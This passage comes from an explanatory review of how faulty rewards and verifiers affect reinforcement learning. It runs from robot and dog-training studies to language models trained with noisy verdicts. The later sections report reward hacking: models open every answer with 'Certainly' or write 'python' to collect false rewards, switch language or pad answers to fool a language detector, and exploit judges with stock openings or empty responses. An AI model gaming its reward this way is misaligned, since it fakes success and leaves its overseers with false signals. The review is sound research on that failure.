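Another remedy keeps the agent's foresight but changes what happens at the goal. If entering the house sends the dog back to the start and the rewards continue, walking the path earns 2.5 every four steps, while the detour earns 1. When Knox and Stone changed the maze this way, robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Foresight became useful when, after training, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route for the robots that had learned to reach the goal reliably. With γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 found another route, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

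This remedy worked best when the robot recalculated the value of every position many times per step. That would take too long in a larger task, so most algorithms mainly update the values of positions near the agent. A robot using this approach averaged 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for one that updated every position. Knox and Stone suspect that early praise made familiar positions look better than unexplored ones.

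### Which added rewards are safe

Programmers can create the same loops when they add bonuses by hand. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles near the start.

A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which bonuses are safe to add without knowing how the environment works. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus for moving from s to s′:

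γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the potential shaping described earlier. If the potential Φ is zero wherever the task can end, the bonuses over a whole run cancel out except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀, so they can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus on moves without this form, there is some environment and some true reward for which the bonus makes a wrong policy score best.

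In the example, without discounting, the potential could be −2 at the start and rise by 0.5 with each step along the path to 0 at the house. If the garden tile next to the path also has a potential of −2, the three good steps in the detour still earn 0.5 each. But stepping into the garden from the tile beside the door, whose potential is −0.5, now brings a penalty of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The rewards for the lap then add up to zero, so the dog has no reason to make it.

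The theorem covers bonuses added to a reward that already describes the task correctly. On their own, safe bonuses give every policy the same value, so they give the dog no reason to go to the house. A trainer whose praise is the only reward therefore can't rely on the theorem. The theorem also concerns which policy is ultimately best, and an agent that stops learning early may still settle on a worse one.

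### Reading a trainer's silence

Trainers often don't respond to an action. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) reports user studies of a simple training task in which 125 of 227 people usually praised correct actions and stayed silent after wrong ones, so their silence meant that the action was wrong. Another 93 usually responded to both, 6 mostly just criticised, and 3 rarely responded.

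An agent that scores silence as zero loses the information in the trainer's silence. Suppose one of four actions is right and the trainer only ever gives praise. An agent that treats silence as a sign of error never repeats a wrong action, and needs 2.5 tries on average to receive its first praise. An agent that scores silence as zero gives failed and untried actions the same value, so if it chooses among them at random, it needs 4 tries on average. Scoring silence as zero can also undo what the agent has learned. If the trainer stops praising an action once the agent has mastered it, the action's average score drifts back towards zero.

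Loftin and colleagues instead treat silence as evidence whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. Let μ⁺ be the chance that a trainer stays silent after an action they consider right, μ⁻ the chance that they stay silent after one they consider wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge the action. Then

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

For a trainer who mostly praises, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the agent initially held a 25% belief that its action was right, silence should lower that belief to about 5%. If the agent wrongly assumed that the trainer mostly criticises, silence would raise it to 67%.

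In one experiment comparing learning methods, people taught a virtual dog to chase rats approaching from 12 positions, with four possible moves for each. The dog learned the right move for all 12 positions in 53% of sessions when it used this method, 17% when it ignored silence, and 19% when it scored silence as zero. A dog choosing at random would be right for 3 of the 12 positions on average and would almost never get them all right.

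Loftin and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent is wrong about the trainer's habits. Simulated trainers taught the agent to reach a goal on a grid, and it had to work out which of 192 possible policies they were teaching. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Agent's assumption | Trainer who mostly praises | Trainer who mostly criticises |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's actual habit | 65 | 51 |
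| No assumption, habit inferred from feedback | 69 | 76 |
| Trainer usually responds to both | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite habit | Usually never learned | Usually never learned |

An agent that expects responses to both right and wrong actions gets almost no information from silence, so it learns more slowly. An agent whose assumption about silence is backwards takes it as approval after mistakes, or as criticism after successes, and usually fails altogether.

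### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Errors in feedback do less harm when an agent also has an accurate reward to learn from. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied a simulated robot that had to wipe a table. Its reward was 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ended the attempt, and −0.01 for every other step. A second agent, already trained on the task, suggested what to do on a quarter of the steps. The baseline was a robot with the same reward but no adviser.

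When all the advice was correct, the robot earned much more reward than it did without advice. It did nearly as well when 95% of the advice was correct, but at 80% it did about as well as it did without advice. Accuracy matters this much partly because a single wrong move can end an attempt. The robot receives advice on a quarter of its steps, so at 80% accuracy it receives wrong advice on 5% of all steps and has a 64% chance of at least one wrong suggestion over 20 steps. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 22%.

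Giving more advice didn't make up for poor quality. When 75% of the suggestions were correct, the robot's reward tended to fall slightly as suggestions became more frequent. When most of the advice was wrong, robots that followed only a quarter of it did much better than robots that followed all of it. With perfect advice, robots that followed a quarter of it still did clearly better than robots that learned without advice.

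A candidate adviser with broader experience gave more useful advice than the one that performed best. The robot could finish by a shorter or a longer route, and the best performer had specialised in the shorter one. It earned more reward than a candidate that had practised both, but it had learned little about the states on the longer route. Robots advised by the specialist did only slightly better than unaided ones, while robots advised by the all-rounder learned faster and earned more reward.

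### More capable agents and faulty rewards

An agent that is better at maximising a faulty reward can do worse at the task. In the 2019 dog-training experiment, people had less success with reward-maximising dogs that could plan ahead than with those that learned by trial and error. Knox and Stone found a similar pattern after they changed their maze to include a pit that ended the attempt. With γ at 0.99, the robot that updated only nearby positions was more likely to reach the goal at least ten times during training than the one that planned almost perfectly. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

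In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on faulty hand-written proxy rewards in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of each agent's neural network, how long the agent trained, how finely it could adjust its actions and how clearly it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

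Sometimes the true reward dropped sharply once the agents' capability passed a threshold. In a version of the traffic task described earlier, agents with smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but those with larger networks blocked the on-ramp.

Pan and colleagues mainly compared more capable trained agents with less capable ones, which doesn't by itself show that training was worse than no training. Laidlaw and colleagues later made that comparison on versions of the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and agents trained on the proxy without a penalty all did worse than the reference policy.

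## Experiments that give language models wrong verdicts

When language models train on mathematics and programming, a verifier usually replaces the human trainer. It compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's program against a set of tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. The no-feedback baseline is again the frozen model.

A widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for each question. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

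Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice. An accurate verifier gives the two right answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average reward, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.433, gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Now suppose the verifier misses one of the right answers and rewards one of the wrong ones. The average advantage is then 0.58 for the two right answers and −0.19 for the six wrong ones. The gap shrinks from 2.31 to 0.77, but right answers still have the higher average. If the verifier had given all eight answers the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

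### How much random error a model can tolerate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate this gap for a verifier with random errors. Let t be the share of right outputs that earn a reward, f the share of wrong outputs that earn one, and p the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is J = t − f. The average reward is

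q = (1 − p)t + pf = t − Jp

A right output earns t on average, which is Jp above the group's average. A wrong output earns f, which is J(1 − p) below it. The difference between them is J, and dividing by the standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)) gives the advantage gap:

J/σ

In the group of eight, the faulty verifier rewarded half of the right answers and a sixth of the wrong ones. J is therefore 1/3, and the gap is 0.333/0.433 = 0.77, as before.

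Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides which way the model moves. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of wrong outputs changes at a rate of

−η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is above 0, wrong outputs become rarer and the model eventually matches one trained on accurate rewards. If J is 0, the model stands still on average, so the feedback is no better or worse than none. If J is below 0, the model unlearns what it knew and ends up worse than with no feedback. The rate is also zero when p is 1, because a model that never produces a right answer has nothing for the verifier to reward.

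A verifier can make many errors before J falls to 0. Suppose a verifier rejects 60% of right outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 20% of the time. Out of 100 outputs, the verifier rewards 8 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so half of the rewards go to wrong outputs. But a right output is still four times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so J is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the model learns. The advantage gap is 0.82, about a third of the 2.5 that an accurate verifier would give.

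This verifier's verdicts are correct 80% of the time. A verifier that rejected everything would be correct just as often, but its J would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from it. Real verifiers can reject this many right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers to general science questions.

### Random errors in programming tasks

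Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They checked each program against a full set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random before using them as rewards. After two passes through about 10,000 problems, they measured how often the model solved new problems at the first attempt, averaging the results over five runs. The frozen model, whose weights were not updated, solved about 12.8%.

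| Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training | Change from the frozen model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Training beat the frozen model whenever J was positive, made almost no difference at 0, and destroyed nearly all of the model's ability at −0.1, though in theory a J so close to 0 should cause only a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model began to write longer answers as it got worse. The training software gave a reward of 0 to any answer over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

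False positives also harm training more than false negatives at the same J. One possible reason is that the gap in the formula depends on σ as well as J. When few programs are correct, a verifier that rejects most of the correct ones gives very few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has more weight. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 with 70% false negatives and 0.7 with 70% false positives, although the difference is smaller in groups of only eight outputs. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when progress should be faster without false negatives, but these models were still far from that stage.

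The claim that random errors affect only the speed of learning also assumes unlimited training. Models with a positive J were still improving when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would all have reached the same accuracy. In practice, training is limited, so slower learning means lower final accuracy.

With a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, even unlimited training can't recover the loss. Rad and colleagues show that the model settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Suppose a model starts at 20% accuracy and the penalty keeps it from rising above 63% with an accurate verifier. With the verifier that rejects 60% of right outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the same model would stop at about 33%. When J is negative, the penalty keeps accuracy from falling to zero, but the model still ends up below its starting point. These results are purely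 theoretical, as the experiments used no penalty.

Other experiments have found larger departures from the theory. In the run described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B learned well despite flipped rewards on 40% of questions, which is consistent with a positive J of 0.2. At 50%, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flipped rewards on only 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. In other experiments, with a fixed budget and a drift penalty, random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points compared with clean training, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from training without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy by about 6 points.

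### Errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid

Egashira and colleagues studied errors in verdicts that depend on what the model writes. Their task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They adjusted its difficulty so that models started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with accurate verdicts. They could check every answer exactly and so track the true reward throughout training, while the model received only the faulty one.

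In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were each trained for 500 steps. Some verifiers made random errors. Others rejected right answers that contained a particular formatting mark, accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, or accepted any output containing a chosen word. The table shows the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
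|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, same sampling as in training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Frozen model, less random sampling | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
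| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The false negatives mostly delayed learning. The formatting mark was common in the answers of models trained with an accurate verifier, so rejecting it penalised the model's usual way of writing. The model learned to leave the mark out and then received accurate verdicts.

This worked even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first almost no correct answer earned a reward, but performance recovered after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

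The incomplete log in the opening example also had only false negatives, yet it led the agent to the worse action, because it missed some of A's successes and recorded all of B's. The agent could not choose A without losing part of its recorded success. In the arithmetic task, the model could avoid the false negatives by giving the same right answer in another form, and a wrong answer never earned a reward. False negatives can still block learning when the model cannot avoid them. For instance, if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, the model receives no signal on those questions.

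False positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model learned to open every response with that word. It still worked through the sums, mostly correctly, and its accuracy rose at first. But once every response earned a reward, all advantages were zero and training stalled, with Qwen still getting more than a third of the questions wrong. Accepting approximate answers led to a similar plateau, because by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn a reward.

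With "python", the true reward collapsed. The models began to write Python-style code followed by an invented result, instead of adding the word to a normal solution. For the sum above, one such response ended with −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

Both verifiers give worse results than accurate feedback, but only the one triggered by "python" gives worse results than no feedback. Qwen's accuracy was 44 points above the frozen model's when the trigger was "Certainly" and 20 points below it when the trigger was "python".

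The plateau's lead depends on the frozen model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Frozen Qwen gets 20.6% right at the training temperature of 1 but 53.3% at 0.6, which cuts the "Certainly" model's lead to 11 points. For OLMo, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 26. If a question counts as solved when any of 16 attempts is right, frozen Qwen at the lower temperature solves 93.8%, compared with 90.0% for the "Certainly" model and 91.0% for the model with accurate training.

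### Why "python" is worse than "Certainly"

Youden's index (J) can't explain the collapse. A verifier whose only errors are false positives rewards every right output, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and never falls below 0. In that range, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will either improve or stay the same. But it assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to earn a reward, and here the model can shift from wrong outputs that the verifier rejects to wrong outputs that it accepts.

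For example, a model might produce 100 outputs for the same question, of which 90 are ordinary and 10 contain "python". Of the ordinary outputs, 18 are right, while all 10 with "python" are wrong. The verifier rewards the 18 right outputs and the 10 with "python", so it accepts 10 of the 82 wrong outputs and J is 0.88. Ordinary outputs get an average reward of 0.2 and an average advantage of −0.18, while outputs with "python" always get a reward of 1 and have an average advantage of 1.60. The model can reliably produce "python" but not right answers, so training shifts it towards code until hardly any right answers remain.

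To predict which triggers will do this, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under an accurate verifier:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y)

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs y that contain trigger t, and A* is an output's advantage calculated from true verdicts. In the example, the average true reward is 0.18, and each output with "python" has a true advantage of −0.47, so C is −0.47. A positive C means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than others.

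Egashira and colleagues tested this on about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they trained one model with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase.

| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
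| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The two phrases with positive conditional advantage come from normal worked solutions. Rewarding them encouraged reasoning that often led to the right answer, so performance rose and then levelled off. The other two phrases have almost the same negative conditional advantage but had opposite effects. "Reason step by" comes from the model's instructions, and the model learned to repeat them instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared half as often at the start. The model learned to answer correctly without it before the false rewards had much effect, and it finished about as well as with accurate verdicts.

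The verifier for "let me verify" was almost harmless because of what the model did early on, so a different model may respond differently to it. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so that trigger did no harm. However, a verifier that accepted approximate answers made the model collapse at almost every tolerance they tried. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

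The effect also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. When it did so 50% of the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally.

### Fewer errors, but all in one direction

A verifier that makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one and removed half of its range, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all too high or all too low. It now accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models did worse, especially OLMo, which collapsed.

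A simple case suggests why. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's calculations are slightly unreliable. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest target is 100, so the reward still favors aiming for the right answer. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, it accepts half the range of errors, but they are all overestimates, so the safest target is about 105.

### Adding occasional accurate verdicts

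Accurate verdicts are often available but too expensive to use throughout training. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one on some steps. When they did this on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The same proportion slowed the "python" collapse only slightly, but using the accurate verifier on every second step prevented it.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, for example by writing "Certainly" before a right answer. The faulty verifier then rewarded every output, so all advantages were zero on the steps that used it, and the models learned only from the accurate steps. A developer who looked only at how often the trigger appeared would wrongly conclude that the remedy had failed.

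### Verifiers with errors of their own

Real verifiers make a mixture of errors that nobody designed, unlike the errors Egashira and colleagues chose for theirs. Programs that compare answers by fixed rules tend to reject too many right answers, because they don't recognise every correct way of writing them. Language models acting as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for one verifier of each kind on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones (J is about 0.90), while the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J is about 0.50).

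Naturally occurring false negatives seem to do fairly little harm. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, yet using a second verifier to catch such mistakes raised average accuracy after training only from 51.82% to 54.46%. That experiment compared training with and without the mistakes, but didn't compare either with the frozen model.

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for verifiers that compare answers with a reference, and also trained a model with such verifiers as judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

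These figures don't establish a general accuracy threshold. They include no judge with accuracy between 81% and 92%, and the judges may have differed in which errors they made as well as how many. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only slow learning, so a fall below the frozen model's performance suggests that the errors weren't random or that they increased during training.

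A judge's accuracy can change with the outputs it assesses. One judge, working without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In a related study cited by Egashira and colleagues, Huang and colleagues compared rule-based checkers with language-model judges in mathematics. The judges were more accurate than the checkers on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, and models trained with them performed worse.

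Models find such weaknesses even when no one planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept responses opening with a phrase that announced reasoning. In training, 94.26% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Empty responses don't solve the problems, so the model lost an ability that the frozen model had.

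Naturally occurring false positives are harmless if the model can't learn to produce them. In one experiment, incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass and raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with repaired tests, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, which suggests that the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

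### Correcting the reward for known errors

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of correcting for a verifier's error rates during training. Gupta and Joshi summarise these methods. The backward correction uses both error rates to replace each reward r with (r − f)/J.

For the verifier that rejects 60% of right outputs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, this turns a reward of 1 into 3 and a reward of 0 into −0.33. A right output then earns 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.33 = 0, as with an accurate verifier. But individual rewards vary far more than accurate ones would, and this variation grows as J approaches 0. If the verifier rejected 85% of right outputs, J would be 0.05 and each reward of 1 would become 18.

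Cai and colleagues apply the correction after GRPO normalizes the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which would undo an earlier correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate it during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. When the false negatives depended on the format of the answer, this method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers the gains were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

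Uncorrected errors can also damage abilities that the training doesn't target. In the same work, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, and neither has been tested against false positives that a model can learn to trigger. If only outputs containing "python" earn false rewards, an average false-positive rate doesn't identify which outputs to correct. Rescaling every reward equally would still leave those outputs with the highest rewards.

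### "Good enough" or "destructive"

*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seem to reach opposite conclusions about wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi explain most of the disagreement by pointing out that the two papers studied different kinds of error.

Plesner and colleagues trained models to write programs and flipped verdicts at random. Flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups left the best score within 2 points of the score from clean training, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that when all the outputs in a group are wrong, a group flip has no effect because they still get the same mark, whereas an individual flip marks one of them as correct. In a group of eight wrong outputs,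 a single false reward gives that output an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

Even in this more optimistic paper, the choice of verifier made a large difference. The best score was 0.704 with a small language model as the verifier and 0.871 with a larger one. These comparisons are with cleaner feedback, not with the frozen model.

Zhu and Kang put a model's own wrong answers in the answer key. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the model often gets 14 by mistake. If the key lists 14, the verifier rewards the mistake and rejects the right answer every time the question appears, so sampling more outputs can't average out the error. The corrupted keys lowered accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' forward correction failed here even when it had the true error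 rates, and only rechecking the answers helped.

These losses are also relative to clean training. Egashira and colleagues describe the result as smaller gains, which implies that the model still improved on the frozen model when it had one attempt at each problem. When it had several attempts and needed only one to be right, it did worse than the frozen model. Whether this feedback was worse than none therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets.

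Researchers still disagree about how to choose a verifier. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, which means making sure that rewarded outputs are right. Rad and colleagues advise them to look at J, though they also warn that false positives are especially dangerous. For example, a rule-based checker that rejects 55% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones would have a J of 0.45, while a judge with the MATH-500 error rates above would have a J of 0.50. The judge is slightly better on J, but the checker is much better on precision. The checker is much safer if the model can learn to trigger the judge's false positives. Otherwise, the model may learn slightly faster with the judge.

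This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results are based on a single training run or a single pair of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi compare only the directions of effects, not their sizes, because the studies' methods differ too much.

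The reliance on Qwen could make wrong verdicts look less harmful than they are. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the Qwen model had seen many of them before. Its MATH-500 score also rose when it was trained with random rewards, so a higher score there is weak evidence that it learned anything from a verifier.

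## Experiments with uninformative feedback

A reward decided by a coin toss carries no information about whether an answer is right. Its Youden's index is 0, so the theory in the previous section predicts no learning. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 after training on random rewards. A model that improves under a faulty verifier may therefore have learned nothing from the verifier's verdicts.

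### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps under several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain over the frozen model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the frozen model | 27.1 |
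| Incorrect label | Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training with any of the rewards improved on the frozen model. Compared with training on the random reward, training on correct answers scored only 7.7 points higher and training on incorrect labels 2.7 points higher, while training on the format reward scored 7.6 points lower.

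For the incorrect labels, Shao and colleagues kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for repeating that answer. They suggest two reasons why this helped. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward often went to mostly sound reasoning. A response also had to state a readable answer to be rewarded, so the reward worked partly like the format reward.

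Random rewards eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points, whether 70%, 30% or only 0.1% of responses were rewarded. Rewarding no responses had no effect, because every advantage is zero when all rewards are identical.

Other model families didn't benefit as much. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under the random, format and incorrect-label rewards, and some performed worse than they had before training.

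The effect of the rewards also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### What changed in the model's answers

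Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the model's gain came from questions on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

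By contrast, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B used code 92.2% of the time but did better without it. Nearly all of its gain came from switching to answers without code.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps it used code in over 99% of its responses, and its accuracy rose. Egashira and colleagues' models collapsed when the verifier accepted any response containing the same word. The results probably differ because the rewarded habit was correlated with correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but not for Egashira and colleagues' models on decimal arithmetic.

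When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses with code, the format reward stopped helping, but incorrect labels still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. The gain from incorrect labels therefore didn't depend on rewarding code. They suggest that training also reduced repetition in the model's answers.

A model's score can improve without any training. Making the frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. According to a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the frozen Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did.

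The frozen model's score with the default prompt was therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Suppose a model can solve 70% of problems but puts only 70% of its answers in a format the scoring program can read. It scores 49%. Any training that makes it always use the readable format will raise its score to 70% without improving its mathematics.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the official chat template, a fixed format that wraps each question as a message to an assistant, substantially lowered the frozen Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method credited with better reasoning should at least beat the untrained model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples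 requires no training.

### Clipping as a source of learning

These results show which habits changed, but they don't explain why random rewards would favour those habits. Over many responses, a random reward raises the probability of each habit as often as it lowers it.

Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which stops reinforcing a shift in probability once it has gone far enough in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token (a word or part of a word) with a probability of 0.10 has a ceiling of 0.12. If its probability goes above that, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still push it down. A token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping never cuts off its rewards. Its floor is 0.68, below which penalties have no effect but rewards still push it up. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already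 does often, even if the rewards are random.

To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. The increase in code disappeared, and random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain over 650 steps. Individual runs without clipping were unstable, and some improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did repeated runs with similar settings and got a different result. Accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that, under their settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

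That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. It compares the typical sizes of the two parts, but random rewards make the larger part push in both directions, so much of it cancels out over many updates, while the smaller part could still add up if it always pushes the same way. The conflicting runs are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that a few runs aren't enough to settle the question.

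### Memorised test problems

A second explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. As noted in the previous section, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text. Wu and colleagues also checked its answers to these incomplete problems, and 53.6% were right, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen couldn't complete any from the same share of the text and answered only 2.0% correctly.

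If random rewards only help a model recall answers, they shouldn't help on problems it has never seen. Wu and colleagues therefore generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each kind. Its answers were rarely exact to the last decimal, so the accurate reward gave partial credit for being close. With this reward, the model improved steadily until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains on 5-step problems, and even less on 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

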